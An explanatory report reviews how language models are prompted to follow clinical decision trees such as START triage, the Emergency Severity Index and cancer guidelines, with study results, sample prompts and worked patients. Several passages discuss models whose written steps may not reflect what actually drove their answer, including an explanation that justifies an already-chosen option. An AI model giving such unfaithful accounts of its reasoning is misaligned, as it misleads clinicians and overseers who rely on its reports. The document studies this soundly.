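# Prompting language models to walk through clinical decision trees, and whether they follow the path they describe

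## Decision trees, START triage and how a language model is asked to follow them

A clinical decision tree is a medical guideline written as a series of questions about a patient, where each answer leads either to another question or to a final decision. Doctors, nurses and ambulance crews use such trees as printed flowcharts. A user can also give a tree as text to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, along with a description of a patient, and ask it to write out every step before it gives the decision. Anyone can then compare the written steps with the flowchart, but the comparison may not show how the model reached its decision. A correct decision can come with steps that differ from the ones the tree prescribes, and even steps that match the tree exactly may have had little to do with how the model arrived at the decision.

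### Why medicine writes guidelines as trees

The older name for a clinical decision tree is "clinical algorithm". Dennstädt, Treffers and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* as a stepwise procedure for decisions about diagnosis and treatment, simple enough for a person to carry out by hand. They distinguish it from the "decision trees" of machine learning, which a computer fits to data. People write a clinical algorithm by reading the evidence, settling on a strategy and choosing the questions.

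Mukabatsinda, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) report in *Is increasing complexity of algorithms the price for higher accuracy?* that health authorities have promoted guidelines of this kind on a large scale since the 1970s. Policy makers who worried about costs had noticed that medical care varied widely and was often inappropriate. In poor countries, nurses often gave the first-line care, and a flowchart could standardise decisions they had less training to make. These flowcharts usually have two answers at each step and exactly one pathway for each patient.

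Part of the case for decision trees is evidence that intuition does worse. Dennstädt and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who showed in 1954 that formal rules typically predicted outcomes better than clinicians' estimates. They also cite the Goldman algorithm of 1982, which identifies heart attacks among emergency patients with chest pain. In a prospective study at several hospitals, it was as sensitive as physicians' ordinary judgement, with fewer false alarms and lower costs.

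Critics have called the approach "cookbook" medicine. A more specific concern is that an algorithm usually ends in a single diagnosis, so a user who stops at the first match can miss a second illness. Mukabatsinda and colleagues compared three algorithms on the records of HIV-positive patients with chronic cough at the University Hospital of Kigali. The most complex one, written locally, reached the correct diagnosis in 95.7% of cases, compared with 88% for one from Médecins sans Frontières and 70% for the simplest, from the World Health Organization. The local algorithm had an advantage because its writers were trainees of the hospital clinicians whose diagnoses served as the standard. Nobody at the hospital had used any of the three in daily practice, and the researchers suspect that complexity is one reason.

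### The START algorithm

START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, sits at the simple end of this range. It sorts the casualties of a disaster into four colours, so that rescuers know whom to treat and move first. The Newport Beach Fire and Marine Department and Hoag Hospital in California developed it in 1983, as an archived US government page, *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, records. The flowchart that Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, print comes down to six questions:

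| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the casualty walk? | Green | Go to 2 |
| 2. Is the casualty breathing? | Go to 4 | Open the airway, go to 3 |
| 3. Does breathing start once the airway is open? | Red | Black |
| 4. Is the breathing rate over 30 a minute? | Red | Go to 5 |
| 5. Is there a radial pulse (a pulse at the wrist), or does capillary refill take less than 2 seconds? | Go to 6 | Control bleeding, red |
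| 6. Does the casualty obey simple commands? | Yellow | Red |

Capillary refill is the time colour takes to return to a fingernail after someone presses on it. Rescuers check either the pulse or the refill, and tag the patient red if the result is bad.

CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a page from the US health department's site on chemical emergencies, defines the triage colours. Green ("minor") casualties have relatively minor injuries and are unlikely to get worse over days. Yellow ("delayed") casualties have injuries that may be life-threatening but should stay stable for several hours. Red ("immediate") casualties need medical attention within minutes, or an hour at most, to survive. Black ("expectant", or "deceased" in some versions) casualties are unlikely to survive given their injuries, the care available or both.

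In a decision tree, each question is a node, each answer that leads onward is a branch, and each final decision is a leaf. START has six nodes and seven leaves but only four colours, because four of the leaves are red. A casualty can get a red tag by starting to breathe when a rescuer opens the airway, by breathing too fast, by having poor circulation or by failing to obey commands. A green, yellow or black tag therefore identifies the whole route through the tree, while a red tag leaves four possible routes. For a casualty who cannot walk but is breathing, the last three questions allow eight combinations of findings, and seven of them end in red.

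It would be natural to assume that everyone means the same tree by "START". They mostly do, but the details drift:

- The original version used capillary refill. A revision in 1996 substituted the radial pulse, and its developers reported better accuracy, especially in the cold.
- The flowchart has boxes for "under 30" and "over 30" and none for exactly 30. Bhalla and colleagues had to decide, and put 30 with the fast breathers.
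- The medical reference site FPnotebook gives red when the pulse is absent *and* refill is slow, where other versions have *or*. A casualty with no wrist pulse but quick refill could then go on to question 6 and end up yellow.
- A short teaching summary, Bond (2011), in *START Triage*, leaves out the airway step and sends everyone who is not breathing straight to red.

These differences between versions matter when someone has to mark an answer right or wrong. A prompt that only names START doesn't specify the version, and the model's training data quite possibly included several. Giving the full text of the tree in the prompt removes most of the ambiguity.

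The evidence suggests that START itself is not very accurate. Bhalla and colleagues applied it to the charts of 100 trauma patients and compared the assigned colours with what happened in hospital. START matched the outcome for 55 patients, gave 12 a more urgent category than they turned out to need (overtriage) and gave 33 a less urgent one (undertriage). Of the 29 patients who needed a major intervention within twelve hours, it put 4 in red. The study was small and retrospective, and most of the injuries came from car crashes and falls, so the exact figures may not carry over to a disaster. Still, a model that applies START perfectly will reproduce its mistakes, so following the tree correctly does not guarantee the right category for the patient.

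### Notation, and two patients

A patient *x* is a list of findings. Running *x* through a tree *T* produces a sequence of branches, the reference path, which ends in an outcome, *T*(*x*). This notation is close to that of *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which turns guideline recommendations into small computer programs and trains a medical model on the results. Every node in its trees is a yes-or-no test on the patient, such as whether age is at least 65, and the tests along the path together determine the leaf. The paper's stated aim is a model that produces the correct output and also reasons along a path consistent with the guideline's.

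What counts as a single node is partly subjective. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for converting guidelines into trees that allows only one clinical variable or threshold per node. Under that rule, START's circulation question would be two nodes, one for pulse and one for capillary refill. *CPGPrompt* (2026), a system for a similar conversion, keeps such compound questions as single "multi-criteria check" nodes. One example is migraine diagnosis, which requires at least two of three features. Two people can therefore draw different trees from the same guideline and get reference paths of different lengths for the same patient.

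The notation also assumes that the findings in *x* are settled. In most tests of language models, a reader has to interpret them from a vignette, a short written description of a patient. Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, had two disaster-medicine specialists assign START colours to 391 vignettes. The specialists agreed on 345 (88%), and a third specialist decided the rest. This agreement is good, but lower than one might hope for with a flowchart of six questions.

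Two invented patients show what the tree does and does not use.

Patient A is walking. He breathes 34 times a minute and has chest pain. His reference path has one branch, "can walk", and *T*(A) is green. His breathing rate would have put him in red at question 4, but the path ends before that question, and START has no question about chest pain. He looks seriously ill and may well be. Bhalla and colleagues cite research on patients who died although START would have tagged them green; tagging elderly patients yellow improved the accuracy.

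Patient B cannot walk, breathes 34 times a minute, has no radial pulse and does not obey commands. The reference path has three steps: B cannot walk, is breathing, and breathes more than 30 times a minute. The path ends there, and *T*(B) is red. The missing pulse and the failure to obey commands are both alarming, but START does not use them because the tree has already reached a leaf.

### Language models and chains of thought

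A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Large Language Models* (2026), an introduction for engineers, explains that developers train it on large collections of text to generate more text by predicting what comes next. The prompt is the text the model receives, and changing it can change the answer. For triage, the prompt would contain the decision tree, the vignette and instructions.

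Conventional triage software would run START's six questions as code, so there would be a record of the path it took. A language model that receives the same tree as text generates a continuation of the prompt without such a record, so researchers have to find out whether anything inside it works through the questions in order.

A prompt can ask for only the triage colour. Franc and colleagues used this approach with GPT-4 in September 2023. Five physicians wrote nine different prompts, and the researchers added to each an instruction to reply with only the colour code. Such answers are easy to score but don't describe the path through the tree. A prompt can instead ask the model to go through the tree node by node, stating the question, the finding that answers it and the branch it takes, and to give the colour last.

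This second kind of prompt belongs to a family of techniques that goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The paper defines a chain of thought as a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer. Its method was to include worked examples with written-out steps in the prompt, so that sufficiently large models would write their own steps. One attraction is that a problem with more steps gets more computation. The steps can help because the model generates its text a piece at a time, and everything it has already written becomes input for the next piece. Once it has written "34 a minute, so over 30", those words can influence which colour it gives, but they don't necessarily do so.

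The vocabulary makes this easy to forget. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical critique of the field's language, observes that chain-of-thought "reasoning" in practice means text the model generates before its answer. It adds that the 2022 paper expressly left open whether the network is "actually" reasoning, a caveat missing from that paper's title.

Since then developers have trained models to produce explicit reasoning steps as they work on a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these "reasoning systems" and gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and invents a justification for each line. The reasoning system considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Models of 2025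 and 2026 often write such reasoning separately from the answer that the user sees. A model following a decision tree may therefore give two accounts of its route, one in the reasoning and one in the answer, and nothing forces them to match.

Free-text answers can also be hard to reduce to a single path. Gan, Uddin and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's performance before and after teaching in mass casualty incident triage*, gave 15 casualty scenarios to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), once before and once after explaining the steps of START in the chat. One response they quote concerns a woman much like patient A: she can walk, but has chest tightness, blurry vision, drooling and weakness. The response first gives her a green tag because she can walk, then recommends a second triage and a red tag because of her symptoms. The green tag follows START and the red tag reflects ordinary medical caution, so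 a grader who wants one colour has to choose between them.

### Three paths for one patient

Suppose a model receives START and a description of patient B, writes out its steps and correctly answers red. There are three different paths to distinguish.

The reference path is the one the tree prescribes for the patient. It has three branches and ends at the breathing rate. The model does not affect it.

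The narrated path is the sequence of branches that the model reports. It can end in the correct colour whether or not it matches the reference path. The model may reproduce the reference path exactly. It may skip the breathing-rate question and report "cannot walk, is breathing, no radial pulse, red", which reaches a different red leaf. Or it may continue to the pulse and commands after the breathing rate has already determined the colour, as a thorough clinician might.

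The followed path consists of the tests in the tree that the model's answer depended on. It is a fact about the model's computation, and a reader cannot determine it from the text alone. The answer may have depended on the breathing rate, as the tree requires, or it may have depended on B's failure to obey commands, with the sentence about breathing making no difference.

Patient B is a poor test of whether a model follows the tree, because three of B's findings are each enough for red. With the breathing rate lowered to 20, START still gives red because of the pulse. With the pulse restored as well, it still gives red because B cannot follow commands. B becomes yellow only when all three findings are normal. So a model that still answers red after someone edits the breathing rate might have ignored the rate or applied the tree correctly.

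A model may also follow no path through the tree. Its answer might come from a general impression of a dying patient, or from descriptions like B's tending to appear near the word "red" in triage material, without any single question in the tree separately affecting the answer. Franc and colleagues suggest something similar when they remark that the system does not inherently use the algorithm a human would. This is a comment on how language models work in general, and their experiment could not test it because the model was only allowed to answer with a colour.

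The three paths allow two comparisons. Path agreement is how closely the narrated path matches the reference path, and anyone with the flowchart can measure it. Faithfulness is how closely the narrated path matches the followed path, and measuring it takes experiments on the model. An account can have either property without the other. A model could recite START flawlessly for patient B while its answer depended only on the missing pulse, in which case its account would have full path agreement but would not be faithful. Another could write "no radial pulse, therefore red" when its answer did depend on the pulse, and that account would be faithful but would not match the reference path.

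## Ways of giving a model the decision tree

To measure path agreement, a researcher needs a definite tree, which fixes the reference path, and a written path from the model to compare with it. Both depend on the prompt. The researcher can name an algorithm and leave the model to recall it, or include the whole tree in the prompt, and can ask for only the answer or for every step. Published tests combine these choices in different ways and often change several at once, so it is hard to tell how much supplying the tree helps.

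### From a name to a diagram

The shortest prompt only names the algorithm: "Use START to triage this casualty." The model then has to rely on whatever version of START it learned in training. If the answer is wrong, you can't tell from the answer alone whether the model misremembered the tree or misapplied it.

A prompt that contains the tree mostly avoids this problem, and there are several ways to write the tree down. This is START's question about the breathing rate in three of them:

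| Form | The breathing-rate question |
|---|---|
| Prose | If the casualty is breathing, count the breaths. Anyone who takes 30 or more a minute is red. For the others, check the circulation next. |
| If-then rule | N4. Is the breathing rate 30 a minute or more? YES: RED. NO: go to N5. |
| JSON | {"N4": {"test": "breathing rate >= 30 per minute", "yes": "RED", "no": "N5"}} |

Prose leaves the order of the questions implicit. Numbered rules state the order and give each node a label that the output can cite. JSON is a plain-text data format that software can read unambiguously, so the same file can go into the prompt and into the program that works out the reference path. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a test built from cancer guidelines, uses nested JSON, in which each answer is a label and everything that follows from that answer sits inside its brackets. This format needs no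 node numbers, but the model has to keep track of the brackets.

The tree can also be an image, if the model accepts images. The model then has to work out where each arrow leads before it can triage anyone, and a misread arrow is hard to distinguish from a mistake in applying the tree. Li and colleagues used images only to prepare their test. They wrote one prompt to have a model convert a screenshot of a guideline into JSON.

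Any such conversion can introduce errors. For a patient whose leukaemia has returned five months after treatment with tretinoin and arsenic trioxide, *MedGUIDE* recommends arsenic trioxide again in its running text, but its sample JSON lists a regimen based on a different class of drug.

A stranger case comes from the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale for hospital emergency departments that runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, wrote it into their prompts as four steps:

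- Step A assigns level 1 to patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention.
- Step B assigns level 2 to patients who are at high risk, confused or in severe pain.
- Step C counts the kinds of resource, such as blood tests or a scan, that the patient will probably need. None means level 5 and one means level 4.
- Step D handles everyone who needs two or more. They get level 3, or level 2 if their vital signs are dangerous.

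The heading is an instruction to follow the rules exactly. But step D upgrades patients whose vital signs are "outside the age-specific danger zone", and the values listed underneath, such as an adult heart rate above 100, are the danger zone. Read literally, the rule upgrades people with normal vital signs. The models quite possibly interpreted the rule as the researchers intended, but if so, they were correcting the supplied tree with what they had learned about the real one in training.

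Gaps are more common than reversals. *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025), a project that uses a language model to write START practice cases, gives the model the algorithm as numbered steps. The steps keep START's gap at exactly 30 breaths a minute and also have no branch for capillary refill of exactly 2 seconds.

No study in this section tested one model on the same tree in two formats. A preference for rules or JSON over prose therefore has to be based on convenience and how easily someone can check the text for mistakes like these.

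### A complete START prompt

The prompt also includes an output template, which specifies what the model should write and in what order. The following prompt combines START written as if-then rules, a template with one line per node, and a description of patient B, the casualty with three separate reasons for a red tag.

```
Triage the casualty described below, using the tree below.
Use this tree even if you know a different version of it.
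Ignore findings that the tree does not ask about.

TREE
N1. Can the casualty walk?
    YES: GREEN.  NO: go to N2.
N2. Is the casualty breathing?
    YES: go to N4.  NO: go to N3.
N3. Does breathing start once a rescuer opens the airway?
    YES: RED.  NO: BLACK.
N4. Is the breathing rate 30 a minute or more?
    YES: RED.  NO: go to N5.
N5. Is there a radial pulse, and does capillary refill take
    less than 2 seconds? If the description gives only one of
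    these findings, use that one.
    YES: go to N6.  NO: RED.
N6. Does the casualty obey simple commands?
    YES: YELLOW.  NO: RED.

OUTPUT
Start at N1. For each node you reach, write one line:
node | finding, quoted word for word | test | YES or NO | next
"Next" is the next node or, at the end of the path, a colour.
If the description lacks the finding, write NOT STATED and stop.
Stop at the first colour. Repeat it on a last line as the triage.

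DESCRIPTION
Adult. Cannot walk. Breathing 34 times a minute. No radial
pulse. Does not obey simple commands.
```

The ideal output has three lines, shown here as the rows of a table, followed by "Triage: RED".

| Node | Quoted finding | Test | Branch | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | "Cannot walk" | Can the casualty walk? | NO | N2 |
| N2 | "Breathing 34 times a minute" | Is the casualty breathing? | YES | N4 |
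| N4 | "Breathing 34 times a minute" | Is the breathing rate 30 a minute or more? | YES | RED |

The pulse and the commands do not appear, because the path ends before N5.

Each field makes a different mistake visible. A program can search the description for the quotation, which catches invented findings. It can also look up whether NO at N1 really leads to N2. Whether the quotation supports the branch is a question of interpretation, and for that a person may have to read the line. The colour comes last so that the lines before it can influence it, though the template cannot make them do so. (A program can also put one node at a time to the model, which takes the choice of the next node away from it.)

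The wording also specifies that exactly 30 breaths a minute counts as fast and that a casualty with a pulse but slow capillary refill is red. Versions of START are unclear or differ on both points.

The NOT STATED rule is harder to get right because vignettes often omit findings. One of Hagiwara and colleagues' printed cases is a 75-year-old woman with an injured leg who cannot walk, breathes 18 times a minute, is alert and obeys commands. Her reference tag is yellow, but the description mentions neither pulse nor capillary refill. Under the prompt above, a model should stop at N5 without assigning a colour. A model that assumes a normal pulse gets the tag right, but the assumption would not show in its output unless the template asked for the quotation.

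### Prompts without the steps

Hagiwara and colleagues tested six models with a prompt that doesn't name START or give its steps. The prompt, which they took from an earlier benchmark, describes a bomb at a football stadium, defines four categories in a sentence each, and instructs the model to give its reasoning in free text, followed by a category. Patient A walks but breathes 34 times a minute and has chest pain. A model could reasonably put him in the category for people who need attention within an hour, but that answer would be marked wrong because the reference tags come from START.

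Claude Opus 4, the newest model tested, matched START on 92% of the synthetic cases and on 66% of 54 adult cases that other researchers had collected from START training materials. GPT-4 scored highest on those 54 cases, with 72%, and scored 85% on the synthetic ones.

The synthetic cases are probably easier because the model that wrote them, Llama 3.1 70B, had START's steps in its prompt, and software discarded every case whose structured findings did not lead to the intended tag. The descriptions are also more repetitive. A set of 54 uses about 187 different words, compared with 310 in the set from training materials. Hagiwara and colleagues argue that the synthetic cases are a good substitute because scores on the two sets correlate at 0.92 across the six models. Much of that correlation comes from one very weak model, Mistral 7B, and without it the published scores correlate at about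 0.55. Even a high correlation is compatible with a gap of 26 percentage points. The 66% seems the safer guide to how well Claude Opus 4 does with this prompt.

A prompt can give the model slightly more guidance by naming the algorithm. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, using the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The researchers prompted seven models to "carefully apply the distinctions and decision-making algorithms" of the ESI but did not include the algorithm. They also asked for a referral clinic in Greek capitals and a prediction of whether the patient would need admission, all in a format for spreadsheets. The reference was the level that the physicians on duty had assigned.

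The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing two neighbouring levels.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the physician |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% |
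| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which contradicts the abstract. The abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 the same scores as DeepSeek, about 0.467 and 61.7% accuracy. All seven models tended to choose more urgent levels than the physicians did. Between 2.1% and 9.6% of each model's answers were unusable because of format errors, such as naming a clinic that did not exist.

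The table does not measure how well the models remember the ESI. The physicians could see their patients, while the models had a short text, sometimes without vital signs. Step C requires a guess about how many kinds of resource a patient will need, and two people who know the algorithm perfectly can guess differently. Nedos and colleagues had no written steps and no second run with the algorithm in the prompt, so they could not separate poor recall from poor application or from ordinary disagreement.

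When a procedure leaves less to judgement, a model can do far better. *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the Modified Early Warning Score, which adds up 0 to 3 points for each of five measurements, including heart rate and temperature. The first prompt named the score and listed the patient's values. With a revised prompt, GPT-4-Turbo calculated the score correctly for all 1,854 simulated patients and GPT-4o was right 96.2% of the time. The task has no branches and the inputs were already numbers, so it avoids most of what makes START difficult for a model. The result does suggest that models from 2023 and 2024 could look up thresholds.

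### ChatGPT and START in 2023

Franc and colleagues ran each of their nine prompts ten times on each of 391 vignettes, for 35,190 runs in total. GPT-4, as it was in September 2023, gave the reference colour in 63.9% of valid answers, a more urgent colour in 32.9% and a less urgent one in 3.1%. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis in which people using START were right 73% of the time.

Accuracy ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best. A program that always answered "green" would have scored 51%, beating the worst prompt, because 201 of the 391 vignettes were green. The article identifies the prompts only by number in its results and does not report which of them spelled out the steps of START, so readers cannot tell from these scores how much supplying the decision tree affects accuracy.

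GPT-4 was also inconsistent. It gave the same colour in all ten repetitions for only 49.3% of the 3,519 prompt-vignette pairs, and for 2.8% of the pairs its answers ranged from red to black. The prompt with the most consistent answers was right only 54.4% of the time, the second-lowest accuracy of the nine prompts.

The study is best read as history now, and its colour-only answers have no bearing on narrated paths.

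The before-and-after test by Gan and colleagues addresses the question more directly. On 31 March 2023, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) triaged 4 of 15 scenarios correctly (26.7%), and after the explanation it triaged 12 correctly (80%). Medical students had averaged 64.3% on the same questionnaire. Ten of ChatGPT's eleven errors in the first round were overtriage, as were all three in the second.

Tripling the number of correct answers is a large improvement, but the test had only 15 scenarios, and ChatGPT answered each one once per round. A standard 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 15 runs from about 52% to 96%. Besides explaining START, the researchers explained the medical abbreviations in the questionnaire and, in the second round, put a reminder to use the newly taught method before every scenario. Everything took place in a single chat, so ChatGPT's first answers were part of the conversation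 when it answered the same scenarios again. The researchers did not run a second round without the lesson, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from repetition.

The triage colours improved a great deal after the lesson, but ChatGPT's descriptions of the patients stayed about as good as before. Gan and colleagues marked what each answer said about walking, breathing, circulation and mental status. Statements about walking were acceptable in 13 of 15 answers both before and after the lesson. For breathing the count was 12 both times, and for the other two it hardly changed. This fits the idea that the lesson taught ChatGPT what to do with the findings. In the first round it had called rates of 24 and 26 breaths a minute elevated, which is clinically sensible but wrong for START. It could still misstate a finding after the lesson. In the second round it gave a red tag to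 the casualty with 26 breaths a minute because the rate was "greater than 30".

### The ESI as rules in the prompt

Srirag and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and put the four ESI steps into every prompt. When the models received a patient's complete record and had to answer with only an ESI level, weighted kappa ranged from 0.592 for GPT-5.5 to 0.701 for Claude Opus 4.6.

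These scores are well above the 0.176 to 0.467 in Thessaloniki, where the models had only the name of the scale. Some of the difference may well come from the supplied rules, but the models, records and patients also differed. Srirag and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of patients for each of the five levels, and a wide spread of levels tends to raise kappa by itself. They did not test the models without the rules, so how much the rules contributed is unknown.

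They mainly wanted to know what happens when the information arrives as a conversation between a nurse and a patient. They cut off each of 425 simulated conversations at five points, the earliest after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint. All six models did worse at every point than with the complete record, and they did not really improve when given more of the conversation. Deleting the first four turns changed the scores, but deleting later turns made almost no difference.

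This gives reason to doubt that a model will follow rules just because they are in its prompt. The later turns contain much of the information needed for steps C and D, and the models could extract it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found more warning signs in the later turns of urgent cases than in those of mild ones, but the levels they assigned barely reflected this. Three emergency clinicians who read 50 of the conversations and chose when to decide reached kappas between 0.887 and 0.943, which shows that the information was usable. The best model under the same conditions reached 0.295.

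Srirag and colleagues also tried a step-by-step prompt that tells the model to extract the clinical findings, identify the branch of the ESI that applies and then choose the level. Only the smaller Qwen model improved with this prompt, and only slightly. Letting the models use their built-in reasoning slightly helped only the smaller Gemma model. The other four models, including both commercial ones, did worse with either approach than with the plain prompt.

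This result is weak evidence against step-by-step templates like the one for START above. The prompt includes an instruction to work through the steps "before answering", but the required reply format has room only for the level, so a model that follows it has nowhere to write the steps. The prompt also contains a shorter version of the ESI that leaves out the vital signs check in step D and puts anyone who needs several resources at level 3, so the model gets two slightly different trees. A fairer test would require a written line at each node and keep the tree the same.

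### Cancer guidelines as JSON

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that supplying the tree helps, because they asked models the same questions with and without it. They used 55 decision trees for 17 types of cancer, published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Fourteen language models wrote patient vignettes to fit the paths through these trees. Each vignette ends in a multiple-choice question about the next step in treatment, with the leaves of its tree as the options. After filtering, 7,747 questions remained.

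Without the tree, GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models, with 64.4% correct. The researchers then repeated the test on 17 of the models with the right tree in the prompt, as JSON, and 16 improved. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5% | 76.9% |
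| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Meditron-70B | 25.3% | 49.0% |
| Medalpaca-7B | 41.2% | 40.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored higher with the tree than GPT-4.1 did without it. Meditron-70B, which was trained on medical text, had the largest relative gain. Its weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to questions with more options, rose from 0.230 to 0.462. DeepSeek-V3 hardly improved, which is odd for such a strong model.

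The paper describes these improvements as clear in its results section but limited in its conclusion. This is partly because the conclusion covers both the supplied tree and a second method, further training on the guidelines without putting them in the prompt. That training made almost no difference for five of the six models that received it. "Clear" seems the better word for the supplied tree, since most models gained between 11 and 20 percentage points. Still, the best model got more than a fifth of the questions wrong with the answer in its prompt.

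Some of those errors may come from flaws in the questions. Six annotators, whom the paper calls medical experts, rated 500 of the original 16,000 questions for clinical quality, and a model trained on their ratings scored the rest. One of the six was a third-year medical student, and the paper lists none as a practising doctor. The filter also accepted questions whose vignette only roughly matched its path, so a model could follow the tree correctly and still miss the reference answer.

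Some questions also contain their own answers, which makes the test too easy. The main sample question in the paper concerns a man with leukaemia. His vignette mentions that "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide for a total of six cycles" and then asks for the next step, and the correct option is arsenic trioxide. The instructions to the models that wrote the vignettes forbade this. A second sample, about a 16-year-old with a bone cancer called Ewing sarcoma, asks whether the team should consider irradiating the whole lung. The correct option is "Consider WLI", the abbreviation for whole lung irradiation. Both samples printed in the paper have this problem, but it is unclear how many of the 7,747 questions do.

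The gain may also come from word matching, because the vignettes paraphrase the text of the nodes. A model with the tree in its prompt may be able to find the right leaf this way, without going through the questions in order. The score depends only on the chosen option, so it doesn't show which method the model used.

For the Ewing sarcoma case, Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 for an explanation. Without the tree, it chose palliative surgery with more chemotherapy, even though the right answer is almost explicit in the question. With the tree, it chose correctly and traced the path from the diagnosis through local treatment and the complete response in the lungs to the leaf. The researchers call this explanation faithful, and it does match the reference path. But GPT-4.1 gave its chosen option in the first sentence, along with a statement that it would follow the flowchart to that option,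 so the explanation reads like a justification of an answer already given.

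## Eligibility rules, and when the order of the questions matters

A model's written steps can cover the right questions in a different order from the guideline. In START, a different order can change the triage colour. In a set of eligibility rules, such as the entry conditions of a clinical trial, the order usually does not affect the result. Anyone marking the steps therefore has to know which kind of rules the model received.

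### When a change of order changes the answer

Eligibility rules often have the form "eligible if P and Q, unless R, except when S". As a logical formula, this is:

eligible = P and Q and (not R, or S)

Parts joined by "and" form a conjunction, which is true only if every part is true. A reader can check the parts in any order, and one failed part makes the person ineligible. However, the exception S has to stay attached to R, because it can stop R from excluding someone but can't make up for failing P.

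The order of the questions matters in START because they lead to different colours. Patient A, who can walk but breathes fast, is green only because the question about walking comes first.

Swapping two neighbouring questions that can each end the path can change the answer only if they lead to different outcomes and some patient can trigger both. A patient who triggers only one gets the same outcome in either order, while a patient who triggers both gets the outcome of whichever question comes first. In a pure conjunction, where a patient must pass every test, any failed test ends in "not eligible", so the order never matters.

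START also contains a conjunction, because a patient must pass all of its last three questions to avoid red. A model that checks patient B's pulse before his breathing rate has left the reference path, but this swap can't give anyone the wrong colour. A model that checks the breathing rate before asking whether the patient can walk has made a real error, even if that patient gets the right colour, because the same procedure would put patient A in red.

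The rules in START could appear in any order if each one stated all its conditions, for instance "red if the casualty cannot walk, is breathing and takes 30 or more breaths a minute". But they would be much longer, and a model that dropped "cannot walk" would make the same mistake as before.

### Four criteria and a missing fact

Consider an invented trial of a diabetes drug. It accepts people who:

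1. are at least 18 years old
2. have type 2 diabetes
3. have never had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas
4. have not taken insulin in the past three months, except during a hospital stay

A 52-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes applies. According to her record, she took insulin for four days last month while in hospital with pneumonia. The record contains nothing about pancreatitis.

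| Criterion | Record | Verdict | Verdict if "not mentioned" means "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 18 | 52 | Met | Met |
| 2. Type 2 diabetes | Yes | Met | Met |
| 3. No pancreatitis | Not mentioned | Unknown | Met |
| 4. No insulin, except in hospital | Insulin, in hospital | Met | Met |
| Overall | | Unknown | Eligible |

The overall verdict is "not eligible" if any criterion is not met. If none fails but at least one is unknown, the overall verdict is unknown. She is eligible only if all four are met.

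Treating "not mentioned" as "absent" makes her eligible. This convention is often sensible, since few records list every illness a patient has not had, but it can count against her. Suppose her record rules out pancreatitis and mentions the insulin, but not where she took it. The convention then makes her ineligible because the exception for a hospital stay doesn't apply, although in both versions the record doesn't settle whether she is eligible.

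A prompt therefore needs to state a convention for missing facts. Some fields have a settled one. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines nine public tests of rule application, including some built on SARA, a collection of cases about US tax law. SARA's rules treat an exception as absent unless the facts prove it. In another of the nine, ShARC, a model has to either answer a question or ask for clarification. Xiao and Cai found two ShARC records with identical rules, facts and dialogue, where the reference answer was "No" in one and a request for clarification in the other. Such conflicts are rare in ShARC, but when they occur, nothing in the input shows which answer will be marked correct.

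Missing facts also call for a different output template. The START prompt in the previous section instructs the model to stop at the first finding that the description lacks. With eligibility rules, a model that stopped at criterion 3 would answer "unknown" even for someone who clearly failed criterion 4, and the order of the criteria would start to matter again. It should continue past an unknown until it finds a failure or reaches the end of the list. (The same logic applies to parts of START. A casualty who cannot walk, is breathing and has no pulse is red whatever the breathing rate.)

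### COVID-19 treatment as a tree, a graph and worked examples

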